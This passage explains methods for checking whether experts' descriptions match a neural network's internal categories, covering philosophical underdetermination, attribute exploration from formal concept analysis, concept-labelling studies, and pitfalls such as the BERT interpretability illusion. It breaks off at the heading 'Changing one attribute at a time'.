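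Davidson does not think that such differences save the idea of rival conceptual schemes. When others think differently from us, he says, no evidence can force us to conclude that the difference lies in their concepts rather than their beliefs. He adds that it would be just as wrong to say that everyone shares one scheme. This matters to an investigator when the waterbird network labels a sparrow beside a lake "waterbird". The network may have misclassified the sparrow, or it may have a category for birds near water. The label is an error when compared with the labels people gave the pictures, but it may not be one when compared with the network's own way of sorting. The investigator has to say which of these comparisons the expert's answer is meant to describe.

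Davidson's argument is about speakers who have beliefs and intentions, so it applies to an image classifier only by analogy. An investigator doesn't have to interpret anything to list the pictures that a classifier treats alike, and the list would be accurate even if nobody could describe what the pictures had in common. But the list doesn't show whether the classifier has a category or the grouping is noise.

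Charity also gives some support to an expert who starts by assuming that a network sorts inputs as people do, but only while the expert is willing to revise that assumption. If a speaker calls every ketch a "yawl", a listener who keeps concluding that the speaker has bad eyesight is no longer interpreting well. An expert who explains every mismatch as the network's mistake is making much the same error.

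### Underdetermination inside a network

Räz finds Quine's problem in the methods that researchers use to look for concepts in networks. One method, network dissection, finds the part of a picture that most strongly activates a neuron and compares it with regions that a separate program has labeled, for example as "airplane". The program has labels for only a limited number of concepts. If the neuron responds to something else, the method can at best return the closest label. A person could inspect the regions instead, but would again face the problem of the plane and the shiny tube.

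Another method, testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), lets the user choose the concept instead of taking it from a limited list. The user supplies pictures that show the concept, such as striped objects, and random pictures as counterexamples. The method finds the direction in the network's activations that best separates the two sets, then measures how closely that direction is associated with a class such as "zebra". But any set of striped objects will share other properties, and the direction may correspond to one of those.

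Räz recommends combining methods that have different weaknesses. Feature visualisation, for example, constructs an artificial picture that strongly activates a neuron, using an optimisation procedure that can go wrong. TCAV doesn't use this procedure, so if both methods find the same concept, the result deserves more confidence than a result from either alone. Räz also suggests using synthetic pictures in which researchers have labelled intermediate concepts, such as body parts and textures, to test whether a method recovers them.

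Both remedies help, but neither removes the need for a standard of correctness. When a person reads the results, all the methods rely on someone naming what the pictures show, and projection enters at that step. Agreement between the methods is then a little like agreement between pathologists with the same training. Synthetic pictures can show that a method works where the answer is known, but not that the name it yields for a group in another network is right.

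Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, give the problem a mathematical form. Let m be the network's function, h the reasoning of a person, and τ a translation from the network's quantities into the person's terms. The network is interpretable to that person if, for every input x,

τ(m(x)) = h(τ(x))

In words, the person gets the same result by translating the network's answer as by translating the input and working out the answer alone.

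More than one translation can satisfy this equation. Barbiero and colleagues give the example of a network that classifies a digit as even or not. It first computes two quantities with Latin names, "nulla" (zero) and "unum" (one). Given a zero, it sets "nulla" to 0 and "unum" to 1, and correctly outputs "even". The equation holds if we translate "unum" as "zero" and "nulla" as "one". The Latin labels then have the opposite of their usual meanings, and the correct output does not reveal this. When the data and the model allow several such translations, the intended one is not *identifiable*, meaning that nobody can work it out without additional information.

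Engineers can supply the additional information during training by tying each internal quantity to a chosen concept. Investigators can also get it afterwards with a probe, a simple test of what the activations contain, which lets them match "unum" with "zero" and then swap the labels. This repair is easy because pictures of zeros and ones are easy to tell apart. It would be harder if two properties always occurred together, as dense nuclei and carcinoma might in a set of slides. No probe could then show which of the two a network responds to, and the investigator would need different slides.

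Researchers who look inside a network must also decide how finely to divide its activity. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether sparse autoencoders recover one complete list of basic components. They trained autoencoders of different sizes on language model activations. Adding some components from a larger autoencoder to a smaller one improved the smaller one's reconstruction of the activations, so the smaller list had been incomplete. But the larger list wasn't basic, because many of its components split into further parts when the researchers trained another autoencoder on them. A component for "Einstein", for example, split into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

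This is close to Burling's problem, with activations in place of kinship terms. The components can still be useful, and Leask and colleagues suggest choosing a size that suits the task. But the number of components, like the number of clusters, is not a finding about the network.

### Do models and people converge?

These arguments would matter less if networks and people ended up with much the same categories anyway. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) makes the related argument that as networks become larger and more capable, they increasingly agree about which inputs are similar, even when one is a vision model given pictures and the other is a language model given their captions. The paper proposes that this happens because the networks all learn from data about the same world and so approach the same statistical model of it. An expert has also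 learned from that world, so projection would be a safer starting point if the hypothesis is right.

There is also evidence of a resemblance to people. In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du, Fu and colleagues (2025) collected 4.7 million judgments from AI models about which of three objects was the odd one out, using 1,854 everyday objects. They could summarise the judgments with 66 dimensions, most of which people could interpret.

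Other results are less encouraging. Huh and colleagues measured agreement by checking how often a picture's nearest neighbours in a vision model matched its caption's nearest neighbours in a language model. The score rose with the models' ability but reached only about 0.16 out of 1, and Huh and colleagues left open whether the rest was noise or a real difference. In *Human alignment of neural network representations*, Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2023) compared image networks with people on odd-one-out judgments. A network's size had almost no effect on how well it matched people, while its training data and objective mattered much more. Networks can therefore become more similar to each other without matching people's judgments much better.

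Even close agreement about similarity wouldn't settle where the boundaries between categories fall. Räz describes research by Zaslavsky and colleagues on how speakers of different languages name the same set of colour samples. The naming systems closely match those that a theory of efficient communication predicts, and they differ mainly in how many colour terms they contain. When the number of terms changes, the whole division of the colours changes. If people who see the same samples can divide them efficiently in several ways, two networks that agree about similarity could too. So convergence is a reason to expect some overlap between an expert's categories and a network's, but any particular category still needs to be checked.

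### Choosing a standard

An investigator can call a description correct if it picks out the same inputs as the model over a stated range. The range matters, as the waterbird pictures with reversed backgrounds showed. Barbiero and colleagues call a model partially interpretable when a person's inferences match it on only some inputs. Nobody can check every possible input, because even black-and-white pictures of 10 by 10 pixels come in 2¹⁰⁰ versions, or about 10³⁰. So the range should be something an investigator can sample, such as all the biopsy tiles from one hospital, and the investigator should say how many exceptions are acceptable. Two descriptions that never differ within that range are equally correct by this standard.

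An investigator who wants to change the network, or to know why it gives an answer, needs a description that matches its internal causes. The property described must produce the internal activity, and that activity must affect the output. One test is to set an internal quantity to a fixed value and measure the average change in the answers. Turning down the "blue feathers" component was such a test, but on only one photograph. The investigator has to specify which layer to test and how finely to divide its activity, since both choices can change the result. A description can match a network's outputs perfectly and still fail this test, because networks with identical outputs can work differently inside. An expert can't tell whether a description passes by looking at pictures, but can suggest which property to manipulate.

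Under the most modest standard, a description passes if people who have it predict the model's outputs better than people who don't. This is close to Burling's advice, since nobody has to claim that the description captures the model's own categories. It suits a doctor who only needs to anticipate when a diagnostic network will go wrong. But whether a description passes depends on who uses it and on which inputs. A wrong description can also pass, as "carcinoma" might if a novice used it only on slides with tumours.

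For most questions, the best default standard is whether the expert's answer matches the network's outputs over a stated range. This doesn't require a theory of the network's interior, and the investigator can check the answer by running the network. If the question is about a group that came from activations, the standard can be membership of that group instead, as long as the investigator names the layer and the clustering. The investigator should write down the standard before the expert answers, because choosing the range afterwards would make it possible to call "Group 2 is carcinoma" either right or wrong.

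## Asking questions that the model's outputs can settle

After writing down what would make an answer correct, the investigator should first ask for the expert's own classification. The investigator shows the expert the test inputs without the model's labels, groups or heat maps, and asks only about the subject, such as which tiles contain carcinoma or which animals are birds. Next, the expert predicts what the model will do with the same inputs, still without having seen any of its behaviour. These predictions are the *blind baseline*. The investigator then shows the expert some of the model's behaviour and asks about the model again, using inputs whose outputs the expert has not seen.

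The order matters because nobody can collect the first two records afterwards. A pathologist who knows that a network labelled a tile cancerous may see the tile differently from then on. The records also help explain why an answer was correct. Suppose an ornithologist correctly predicts that the waterbird network will label a sparrow beside a lake "waterbird". If the ornithologist had earlier recognised the sparrow and expected the label "landbird", they have probably learned something from the network's behaviour. If they had mistaken the sparrow for a sandpiper, they were projecting their own category onto the network and happened to be right.

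### Replacing "What is this category?"

An expert can answer "What is this category?" without making any claim about the model's behaviour. Other questions have answers that can be checked against the model's outputs. The simplest is "What will the model output for this picture?", and the investigator checks the answer by running the model on the picture.

When a group has no name, the investigator can still ask the expert, "Which two of these three pictures does the model put in the same group?" Unless exactly two of the pictures share a group, the expert also needs the options "all three" and "none". The same question can test a description of a group. If someone who has read the description but seen no examples of the group can pick the right pair, the description contains useful information about the group.

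A more general question is "Does every input that the model puts in A have property B?" A single counterexample is enough to answer no. The investigator should also ask the converse, whether the model puts every input with property B in A. For example, "Group 2 is carcinoma" combines the claim that every tile dominated by group 2 contains carcinoma with the claim that group 2 dominates every tile with carcinoma. The normal epithelium in the healthy slides refutes the first claim but leaves the second open.

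Some evidence suggests that experts convey more by judging particular cases than by stating rules. In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) worked with two education experts who had written instructions for sorting tutors' remarks into 30 classes. Six language models applied an early version of the instructions, and the researchers looked for remarks on which the models disagreed. In one condition, each expert answered 36 general questions about the rules without seeing the remarks the questions were based on. In another, each expert classified 60 disputed remarks and gave reasons, without seeing the models' labels. A language model then used the experts' answers to revise the instructions.

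With the revision based on classified remarks, the six models matched the experts' labels 64.9 percent of the time, compared with 60.5 percent for the best revision based on general questions. Both tasks took each expert nearly three hours. The experts always classified the remarks last, so practice may explain some of the difference. Because the researchers scored the models against the experts' labels, the result is most relevant to recording an expert's own classification. It only suggests that particular cases would also work better for questions about a model.

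### Attribute exploration

As the number of properties grows, there are soon too many possible implications to ask about each one. Three properties give 8 possible sets of properties and so 64 pairs of a premise and a conclusion, while ten properties give more than a million pairs. *Attribute exploration* is an algorithm that selects a small number of questions whose answers settle all the others.

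The algorithm comes from *formal concept analysis*, a branch of mathematics that Rudolf Wille introduced in the early 1980s. It starts with a table that has a row for each object, a column for each property, and a cross wherever an object has a property. *Introduction to Formal Concept Analysis and Its Applications in Information Retrieval* (Ignatov, 2017) uses a table whose rows are an equilateral triangle, a right-angled triangle, a rectangle and a square. The four properties are three corners, four corners, a right angle and equal sides.

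A *formal concept* pairs a set of objects with a set of properties. The properties are exactly those that all the objects share, and the objects are exactly those that have all the properties. The equilateral triangle and the square form a concept with the property "equal sides". The rectangle and the square form another, with "four corners" and "right angle". One concept sits below another if all its objects also belong to the other. These concepts form a hierarchy called a *concept lattice*, in which, unlike in a tree, a concept can sit directly below several others.

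In this table, every shape with four corners also has a right angle. That might be true of all shapes or only of the four examples, and in attribute exploration an expert decides which. A geometer would reject the implication and name a rhombus, which has four corners but doesn't need a right angle. The rhombus then becomes a new row in the table.

Borchmann (2018), in *A General Form of Attribute Exploration*, sets out the procedure formally. For a set of properties P, let P′ be the objects in the table that have all of them, and let P″ be all the properties that those objects share. The algorithm then runs as follows:

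1. Find a set P for which P″ contains further properties that do not already follow from the accepted implications.
2. Ask the expert whether everything with the properties in P also has those in P″.
3. If the expert says yes, add the implication to the accepted list. If the expert says no, ask for a counterexample and add it to the table.
4. Stop when no such set P remains.

At that point, every possible implication either follows from the accepted ones or has a counterexample in the table. The algorithm always stops if the list of properties is finite. Borchmann also shows that it never asks a question whose answer follows from earlier answers, and that the list of accepted implications is as short as possible. The program in *FCA using the Concept Explorer in 2024* (2024) generates the questions, so investigators don't have to work them out by hand.

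### Who decides whether an implication holds

In Borchmann's definition, an expert is a function that takes an implication and returns either acceptance or a counterexample. A counterexample must violate that implication and be consistent with every implication the expert accepts. The definition doesn't require the expert to be right about anything. Borchmann's main theorem is that when the algorithm stops, the implications that hold in the table are exactly those the expert accepts.

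The classical method therefore recovers the expert's scheme by design. That suits someone building a medical database, but an investigator studying a network needs the network's own scheme. Suppose an ornithologist accepts the implication "everything the network labels 'bird' has feathers". The algorithm adds it to the list without running the network, then skips every later question whose answer follows from it. If the ornithologist answered from their own concept of a bird, the skipped questions can include the ones that would have revealed the error.

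To study the model's categories, the investigator has to use the model's outputs to fill in the column for the model's category. The expert proposes properties, says which pictures have them, and suggests pictures that might refute an implication. An implication that involves the model's category fails if the outputs contain a counterexample, whatever the expert thinks of it. Implications that involve only the expert's properties, such as "everything with feathers has a beak", remain claims about the pictures and don't depend on the model's outputs.

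The drawback of this change is that a model's outputs can refute an implication but can't confirm it, because another picture could always be a counterexample. Blum, Koudijs and colleagues (2023) faced this problem in *Learning Horn Envelopes via Queries from Language Models*, where they put trained networks in the expert's place. A network can classify any example, but it can't confirm that a list of rules describes it completely, so they tested the rules on random batches of examples. If the rules disagreed with the network on an example, it served as a counterexample. If they agreed on the whole batch, any remaining difference was probably small. For instance, if a rule fails on 1 percent of inputs, the chance that a random batch of 300 contains no failure is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent.

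Networks also don't have to follow rules of this kind. Suppose a classifier labels a picture "bird" if it shows feathers or sky. Feathers or sky alone then implies the label, but the label implies neither, and no implication between sets of properties can express "feathers or sky". Blum and colleagues point out that an older algorithm for learning such rules may never stop on a network like this. Their version always stops and returns the tightest approximation that such rules allow, but its worst-case running time grows exponentially. They tested it on language models from the BERT family by turning combinations of gender, occupation, period and place into sentences. The rules they extracted revealed gender biases about occupations.

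### Five winged animals

Whether an animal counts as a bird can depend on who decides. In an invented example with five pictures of winged animals, the expert calls an animal a bird if it has feathers, while the model labels it "bird" if it appears against the sky.

| Picture | Feathers | Against the sky | Expert's "bird" | Model's "bird" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparrow flying | yes | yes | yes | yes |
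| Sparrow on the ground | yes | no | yes | no |
| Ostrich | yes | no | yes | no |
| Bat flying | no | yes | no | yes |
| Bat in a cave | no | no | no | no |

The exploration uses three properties: feathers, sky and "bird". It starts with an empty table, so it first proposes that every animal has all three properties. Suppose the expert has the final say. The expert rejects this proposal by citing the bat in the cave, which has none of them. The algorithm then proposes that every bird has feathers and appears against the sky, and the expert rejects that by citing the ostrich. The algorithm next proposes that every bird has feathers, and the expert accepts. The expert uses the flying bat to reject the proposal that everything against the sky has feathers and is a bird. Finally, the expert accepts that everything with feathers is a bird, and the algorithm stops.

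When the model's outputs settle the questions, the investigator can look up every answer, because the stated range is only these five pictures. The bat in the cave again refutes the first proposal. The flying bat refutes the proposal that everything the model labels "bird" has feathers and appears against the sky. No picture refutes the weaker proposal that everything with the label appears against the sky, or the converse, that everything against the sky gets the label. The ostrich refutes the last proposal, that everything with feathers appears against the sky and gets the label.

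Each exploration takes five questions and leaves two implications, from which all the other valid ones follow:

- Expert: bird → feathers, and feathers → bird.
- Model: bird → sky, and sky → bird.

Each table also produces four concepts:

| Animals in the concept | Shared properties, expert's "bird" | Shared properties, model's "bird" |
|---|---|---|
| All five | none | none |
| Both sparrows and the ostrich | feathers, bird | feathers |
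| Flying sparrow and flying bat | sky | sky, bird |
| Flying sparrow | feathers, sky, bird | feathers, sky, bird |

Both lattices are diamonds, with one concept at the top, two in the middle and one at the bottom, and they contain the same four sets of animals. Only the position of the word "bird" differs, yet the expert and the model disagree about three of the five animals: the sparrow on the ground, the ostrich and the flying bat. An investigator who compared the lattices' shapes or counted their concepts would miss this disagreement.

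The remedy is to keep both "bird" columns in one table. The algorithm then has to check whether everything the expert calls a bird also gets the model's label. The sparrow on the ground and the ostrich show that it doesn't, and the flying bat shows that the model also labels something the expert doesn't call a bird. The expert and the model agree on the flying sparrow and the bat in the cave, so those pictures can't distinguish the two categories, and the choice of pictures matters as much as the choice of questions.

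Even the correct result doesn't show whether the model's label tracks sky or flying, because both animals with that label are flying against the sky. Testing the model on a sparrow perched on a wire with sky behind it would separate the two descriptions. If the expert had proposed feathers as the only property, the ostrich would refute "feathers → bird" for the model and the flying bat would refute "bird → feathers". The exploration would then end with no implications and no hint that the sky mattered.

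### Where the properties come from

An investigator can elicit the properties from the expert or supply them from a list. A standard way to elicit them is the *repertory grid*, which the psychologist George Kelly developed in the 1950s to study how people understand one another. The interviewer presents three items and asks how two of them are alike but different from the third. The answer and its opposite become a column in a table, and the interviewee rates every item on that pair. An ornithologist comparing a sparrow, an ostrich and a bat might offer the pair "feathers or fur".

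Experts can apply properties they have named themselves more reliably than unfamiliar ones. But the grid finds only distinctions that occur to the expert, and an ornithologist has learned to ignore the background. The investigator can partly correct for this by using the model's outputs to choose the three pictures. An ornithologist who is told that the model grouped the flying sparrow with the flying bat and left out the ostrich can easily answer, "both are in the sky". This step belongs after the blind baseline because it shows the expert how the model behaves.

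A supplied list can contain properties that no expert would mention. In *Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations using Concept Induction over Background Knowledge*, Dalal labeled 64 neurons in a network that classifies scenes, using a hierarchy of about two million classes derived from Wikipedia. For each neuron, a reasoning program searched the hierarchy for a class that covered the pictures that activated the neuron strongly and excluded those that activated it weakly or not at all. This method is called *concept induction*.

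Dalal checked the labels on new pictures from a web search, and confirmed a label if at least 80 percent of its pictures activated the neuron. The label "river water" fit one neuron's original pictures almost perfectly, with a coverage score of 0.995, but only 32 percent of the new pictures of river water activated that neuron. With two million classes to choose from, some will fit a limited set of pictures by chance, so the test on new pictures is essential.

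The test checked whether pictures of the labelled thing activated a neuron, but not whether other pictures did too. Dalal confirmed the label "building" for another neuron because 89 percent of the new pictures of buildings activated it, but so did 72 percent of the pictures of other things, so activation is poor evidence that a picture shows a building. The size of the vocabulary didn't determine how many labels were confirmed. The Wikipedia classes yielded 20 confirmed labels, a list of 20,000 common English words yielded 8, and GPT-4, which proposed labels without a fixed list, yielded 27.

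Labels can also change when the vocabulary stays the same but a different annotator applies it. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) studied 512 neurons in another scene classifier. The method labels each neuron with the combination of up to three concepts whose locations in the pictures best match where the neuron is active. One version used locations marked by people, and the other used locations that a separate network marked in the same pictures with the same list of concepts.

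La Rosa and Gilpin divided each neuron's activity into five ranges, from weakest to strongest, and labelled each range separately. The two versions shared between 82 and 91 percent of their labels in the three weakest ranges, but only 70 percent in the next and 56 percent in the strongest. The neurons were the same, so the differences came from the annotations. For example, one neuron was labelled a "CD player" detector using the human annotations and a "video player" detector using the network's. Other differences arose because the list had no word for the pattern a neuron responded to, and the two versions used different substitutes.

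An unsuitable vocabulary does more damage. La Rosa and Gilpin used annotated pictures of general scenes to label neurons in a bird species classifier, and the best-matching labels for the strongest activity included "pool table" and "car". They asked 100 people to rate how many of the concepts in such labels were relevant to the task, from 1 (none) to 5 (all). The average rating was 1.5 for labels from the general scenes and 4.3 for labels from bird pictures and a vocabulary adapted to birds.

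They also describe a good way to combine the two kinds of vocabulary. One neuron seemed to respond to shop windows, but the list lacked that concept and the method had labeled the neuron "trade name". They added the missing concept, and the new label matched the neuron's activity better. A user can add words to the list but can't choose the label, because the method ignores any word that fits worse than the existing ones. So the expert suggests concepts, as in the revised form of attribute exploration, and the method chooses between them by how well they match the neuron's activity. The other network still has to find shop windows correctly, so its errors can affect the result.

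An investigator can start with properties from the expert, add others from a list that includes backgrounds, colours and camera angles, and then discard those that don't fit the model's behaviour. They should report where the properties came from and who labelled the pictures with them.

### When experts contradict each other

Experts may disagree about which pictures have a property, and the model's outputs can't settle the disagreement. If one pathologist sees dense nuclei in a tile and another doesn't, running the cancer network shows only its output for that tile.

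Settling experts' disagreements by majority vote can produce a view that none of them holds. Suppose three pathologists all accept that dense nuclei and irregular glands together imply carcinoma. In one tile, the first pathologist sees both features and diagnoses carcinoma. The second sees only dense nuclei, the third sees only irregular glands, and neither diagnoses carcinoma. By two votes to one on each question, the tile has dense nuclei and irregular glands but isn't carcinoma. The merged table therefore violates a rule that all three accept.

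Felde and Stumme (2022), in *Attribute Exploration with Multiple Contradicting Partial Experts*, argue that merging incompatible answers discards information and introduces such artefacts, unless the correct answers are available elsewhere. They keep each expert's view separate and explore only the implications the experts share. Experts can mark a cell "unknown", and the method identifies their conflicts without trying to resolve them.

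This preserves the disagreement but takes more of the experts' time. An implication is shared only if every expert accepts it, so an investigator may have to put each question to the whole panel. Felde and Stumme also discuss finding the views that smaller groups share, and a panel of five contains 26 groups of two or more. For most studies of a model, it's enough to find the properties on which the experts conflict and either define those properties more precisely or keep a separate column for each expert, with no vote needed on the column for the model's category.

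### Replacing the expert with documents

Human experts are expensive, and they find long series of implications tedious. Yang and Lee (2026), in *Verifiable Knowledge Expansion through Retrieval-Grounded Formal Concept Analysis*, replaced the expert with a small language model that answers from retrieved documents. They applied this method to rare ataxias, diseases that impair coordination. One implication might be that every disease with ataxia, tremor and a shrunken cerebellum also causes slurred speech. The program retrieves descriptions of relevant diseases, and the language model looks for one with the first three features but not the fourth. If the model finds such a disease, it is added to the table as a counterexample. If the model finds none after checking up to ten candidates, the program accepts the implication.

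An implication was accepted when a short search found no counterexample, and many accepted implications were false. Yang and Lee compared the results with medical curators' annotations. In runs that began with 10 features, only 16 to 27 percent of the implications they could score held in those annotations, depending on the language model. With 20 starting features, the range was 15 to 57 percent. Some of the errors arose because the documents often omitted features that the curators had recorded.

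The program also never withdrew an accepted implication when it later found a conflict. In one run with 20 starting features, it logged 132 contradictions. The log is still useful because a specialist can read each counterexample and check the text behind it, whereas a human expert's unexplained "yes" is harder to check.

The cost is small. In a separate test that fixed the diseases and features in advance, using GPT-4o-mini to judge all 19,520 combinations of 122 diseases and 160 features cost $0.38. In an exploration without documents, asking GPT-4o 405 questions cost $6.56. But a document-based system has the same limitation as a human expert when the question is about another model. Given a field guide to birds, it would reject "everything against the sky is a bird" by citing bats, even if the classifier labels every bat against the sky "bird". The system can help fill in the property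 columns, but the entries in the column for the model's category still have to come from the model.

### Asking the model without an expert

If the model under study is a language model, the investigator can ask it about categories directly. Funk, Hosemann and colleagues did this with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 in *Towards Ontology Construction with Language Models* (2023). They gave it a starting category such as "animals", asked for its subcategories and then for the subcategories of those, and used further questions to verify each answer and find its place in the hierarchy. They knew of no case where the older algorithms that question human experts had been used in practice, and suggested that one obvious problem was how monotonous the questioning is.

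Building the animal hierarchy of 976 categories took about 34 GPT-3.5 prompts per category, or some 33,000 in all, and cost only $7.68. Nine hierarchies with about 5,100 categories in total cost $44. Funk and colleagues had no correct hierarchy to compare the results with, so they could only inspect them themselves, and they judged them reasonable.

The investigators asked GPT-3.5 for "subcategories" because that word gave the most convincing answers, and they kept an answer only if its opening words recurred often enough across 100 repetitions. "Show goats" had no subcategories when they required 20 occurrences, but "Nigerian Dwarf show goats" appeared when they required 10. The depth of the hierarchy therefore depends partly on the investigators' settings, as the number of clusters does in an image network.

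The answers also did not always form a hierarchy. GPT-3.5 classified hospitals as healthcare facilities and healthcare facilities as commercial buildings, but answered no when asked whether hospitals were commercial buildings. Funk and colleagues imposed consistency by assuming that these links were transitive, so their hierarchy can include links that contradict the model's direct answers.

A language model's description of its categories may also differ from how it sorts particular cases. For example, a model may define "metaphor" correctly and then miss the metaphors in a text. The description is an output, but it can settle only questions about how the model describes its categories. An investigator who wants to learn how the model sorts pictures has to give it pictures to sort.

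Xiong and Staab (2025), in *From Tokens to Lattices*, derive a hierarchy from the probabilities that language models assign to missing words, without asking the models for the hierarchy itself. They take a sentence of the form "the … is an animal that can …", supply one of the missing words, and measure the probability of the other. Repeating this for many animals and abilities produces a table of probabilities. They rescale the probabilities, put a cross wherever the result exceeds a threshold, and calculate the concept lattice from the crosses. The method involves no human expert, and a large batch of sentences needs only one pass through the model.

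The concepts have no names at first, and some have no common name. Xiong and Staab give the example of birds that can swim and hunt. The method is therefore useful for finding groupings that an expert would not have proposed. But in the method's basic form, researchers choose the animals, abilities, sentences and threshold. Anyone can describe the nameless birds in ordinary words because "swim" and "hunt" were on the list of abilities. If the model sorted animals by something missing from that list, the lattice would not show it.

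## Choosing the examples the expert sees

Suppose an ornithologist sees only the twenty pictures that a network most confidently labels "waterbird", and all twenty show ducks on lakes. "Waterbirds" describes every picture, but so do "birds on water" and "lakes". If the network also gives the label to a sparrow beside a lake, these pictures would not show it, and the investigator has produced a false match by choosing only pictures on which the network and the ornithologist agree.

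An investigator can show the expert the strongest examples of a category, random members, members near its boundary, near misses just outside it, or inputs edited in one respect, and each choice leaves out different information about the category.

### The strongest examples

The strongest examples of an internal category are the inputs that produce the most activity in the part of the network under study. Researchers often start with them because they tend to look alike, which makes the category easy to name. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues found in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) that this resemblance can be misleading. BERT, an early language model from Google, turns each sentence into 768 numbers. The researchers picked one of these, neuron 221, and looked for the sentences that gave it the highest values.

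The top sentences among 164,246 questions from Quora were about the meanings of various songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia passages began with dates and described historical events, and those from novels described characters taking something out of a pocket, coat or briefcase. Someone who had seen only the Quora questions would probably have called the category "questions about songs", and the top examples would have supported that name.

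Bolukbasi and colleagues then checked how common this was. Annotators looked at sets of ten sentences and noted any pattern, without knowing how the researchers had chosen each set. Each set contained the strongest examples for a neuron, the strongest examples for a random weighted combination of the 768 numbers, or random sentences. Both annotators found a pattern in 80 percent of the neuron sets, 82 percent of the random-combination sets and 14 percent of the random-sentence sets. A pattern among the strongest examples is therefore almost no evidence that a neuron is a meaningful unit, because a random combination produces one just as often. The patterns also changed with the source of the text, and a neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns across four collections.

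Part of the explanation is that BERT gives similar sentences similar numbers, so the ten highest-scoring sentences are often close neighbours that resemble each other for reasons unrelated to the neuron. Each collection also occupies its own region of the space these numbers define, so the neighbours differ from one collection to the next. Differences between annotators contributed too, with one finding an average of 0.56 patterns per set and another finding 1.6.

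Some neurons did track the same thing in all four collections, but finding them required looking beyond the top ten sentences. The researchers divided the sentences into five bands by a neuron's activity and counted how often common words occurred in each. Within a single collection, a word's frequency rose or fell steadily across the five bands for 23 to 30 percent of neuron-word pairs. Only 1.9 percent of pairs showed a steady trend in all four collections, but that is still far more than expected by chance. Five bands in random order would form a steady trend once in 60 tries in one collection, and much less often in all four.

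BERT dates from 2018, and these percentages may not apply to newer models or to the components that sparse autoencoders extract. But similar problems appear in later work, such as Dalal's "river water" label and La Rosa and Gilpin's study, in which labels changed with the annotator. Some researchers now sample examples from the whole range of activity instead of only the top.

### Random members and members near the boundary

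Randomly chosen examples show the expert what kinds of members a category has, and in what proportions. Liu and colleagues used 32 random tiles for each group in their colon-cancer study. If a tenth of a group's tiles don't fit a description, the chance that all 32 sampled tiles fit it is 0.9³², or about 3 percent. If only a twentieth don't fit, the chance is about 19 percent, so a sample of this size can easily miss a small exception.

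A larger sample doesn't help if it is drawn from the wrong set of images. Random tiles from slides with tumours would not have revealed the normal epithelium in group 2 of the prostate network, however many were sampled. A random sample of a category's members also can't show what the category leaves out. If a network labels gulls "waterbird" only when they are near water, every gull in a sample from that category will be near water, and the expert won't learn that the network doesn't label gulls in car parks "waterbird".

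Members near the boundary are inputs that only just qualify, such as a picture that a classifier labels "waterbird" with 51 percent confidence. They can show what changes the decision, since the network might apply the label to a gull on wet sand but not to a similar gull on dry sand. But many such pictures are blurred or unusual, and an expert who sees nothing else may conclude that the category is noise. For an internal component, the investigator also has to decide where the boundary lies, because activity can vary gradually from strong to very weak.

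### Comparing a category with its neighbour

Near misses are inputs that resemble a category's members but fall outside it. One place to find them is in a neighbouring category. In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a program that shows an expert two similar categories side by side. They tried it on 16,384 features, which are components that a sparse autoencoder had extracted from Google's language model Gemma-2-9b. For each feature, the program had 20 pieces of text, five from each of four bands of the feature's activity, and three explanations written by different language models.

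Three researchers in model interpretability tested the program. One had a master's degree and a year and a half of experience in the field, and the other two were PhD students with three years and one year of experience. Unlike the pathologists in earlier examples, they specialized in examining models.

Each expert spent about two hours labelling, in three stages. They first judged whether the boundary between two similar features made sense. They then judged whether each feature's explanations matched its examples. When the explanations didn't match, the experts decided whether the feature had no coherent pattern or the explanations had missed one, either in the spelling of the words or in their context. In each stage, a small classifier was trained on the expert's labels and then labelled the remaining features.

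One pair shows why the comparison helps. The first feature responded to words beginning with "sta", such as "station", "static" and "Stanford", and the second responded only to "state". One expert noticed that the first feature seemed to cover every word beginning with "sta" except "state", and called the boundary arbitrary. Each feature's explanation was correct on its own. An expert who saw only the first feature's examples would have had no reason to suspect a gap, because the missing word wouldn't be among them. Kim and colleagues cite earlier work by Chanin and others on the same kind of gap, in which a feature seems to track a concept but leaves out arbitrary exceptions that activate another feature.

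This conclusion is tentative because the side-by-side view showed only eight examples per feature, too few to establish a rule about every word beginning with "sta". Running the model on "stage", "stamp" and "statement" would test that rule, but the program didn't let experts enter their own text, and one of them asked for that ability. "Arbitrary" is also a human judgement. If the question is how the features divide words, a consistent boundary around "state" is a correct answer, however odd it looks. It is a defect only for someone who needs one feature to capture the whole concept.

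The totals for all 16,384 features are less informative than this example. Each expert gave a final category to only about 100 features, and the classifier labelled the rest. In all three sessions, about half the features were labelled as well explained and most of the others as having no coherent pattern. But the number labelled as having explanations that missed a spelling pattern was 70 in one session, 1,187 in another and 820 in the third. Each of those totals was based on three to six features that the expert had put in that category.

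Kim and colleagues compared the labels for 233 features with reference labels that one of them had settled with help from a language model. They used macro-F1, a score that gives rare categories as much weight as common ones and equals 1 when every label matches. The experts' labels scored between 0.60 and 0.65, and the classifier's between 0.23 and 0.29. The reference labels are themselves an opinion. The 233 features were also unusually hard, because the program was designed to send the experts many ambiguous cases. A test that uses mainly boundary cases can't show how often a description fails on ordinary inputs.

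### When the explanation comes first

The experts could read the machine-written explanations before or after the examples, and the order seems to have mattered. The program grouped similar phrases from the three explanations and displayed them as a summary. For one feature, an expert first read the summary "missing", looked for that idea in the examples, found few matches and rejected the explanation. In the last stage, the expert noticed that the examples expressed the idea in other words, such as "citation omitted", and reversed the decision. The expert reversed two other decisions in the same way.

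The other two experts formed their own idea from the examples first, and Kim and colleagues did not see this problem in their work. But explanations could still influence them when the examples were ambiguous. One of the two found no pattern in a feature's examples and took a candidate from the summary, "careful examination of records", but rejected it after rereading the examples and finding several mismatches.

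Three reversals by one person are weak evidence, especially since the experts chose their own reading order. Still, Kim and colleagues recommend showing the examples first, which takes no extra work, though in the first stage their own program displayed the highest-scoring explanation above each feature's examples. Agreement between the three language models doesn't remove the risk either, since they may share tendencies.

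### Changing one attribute at a time

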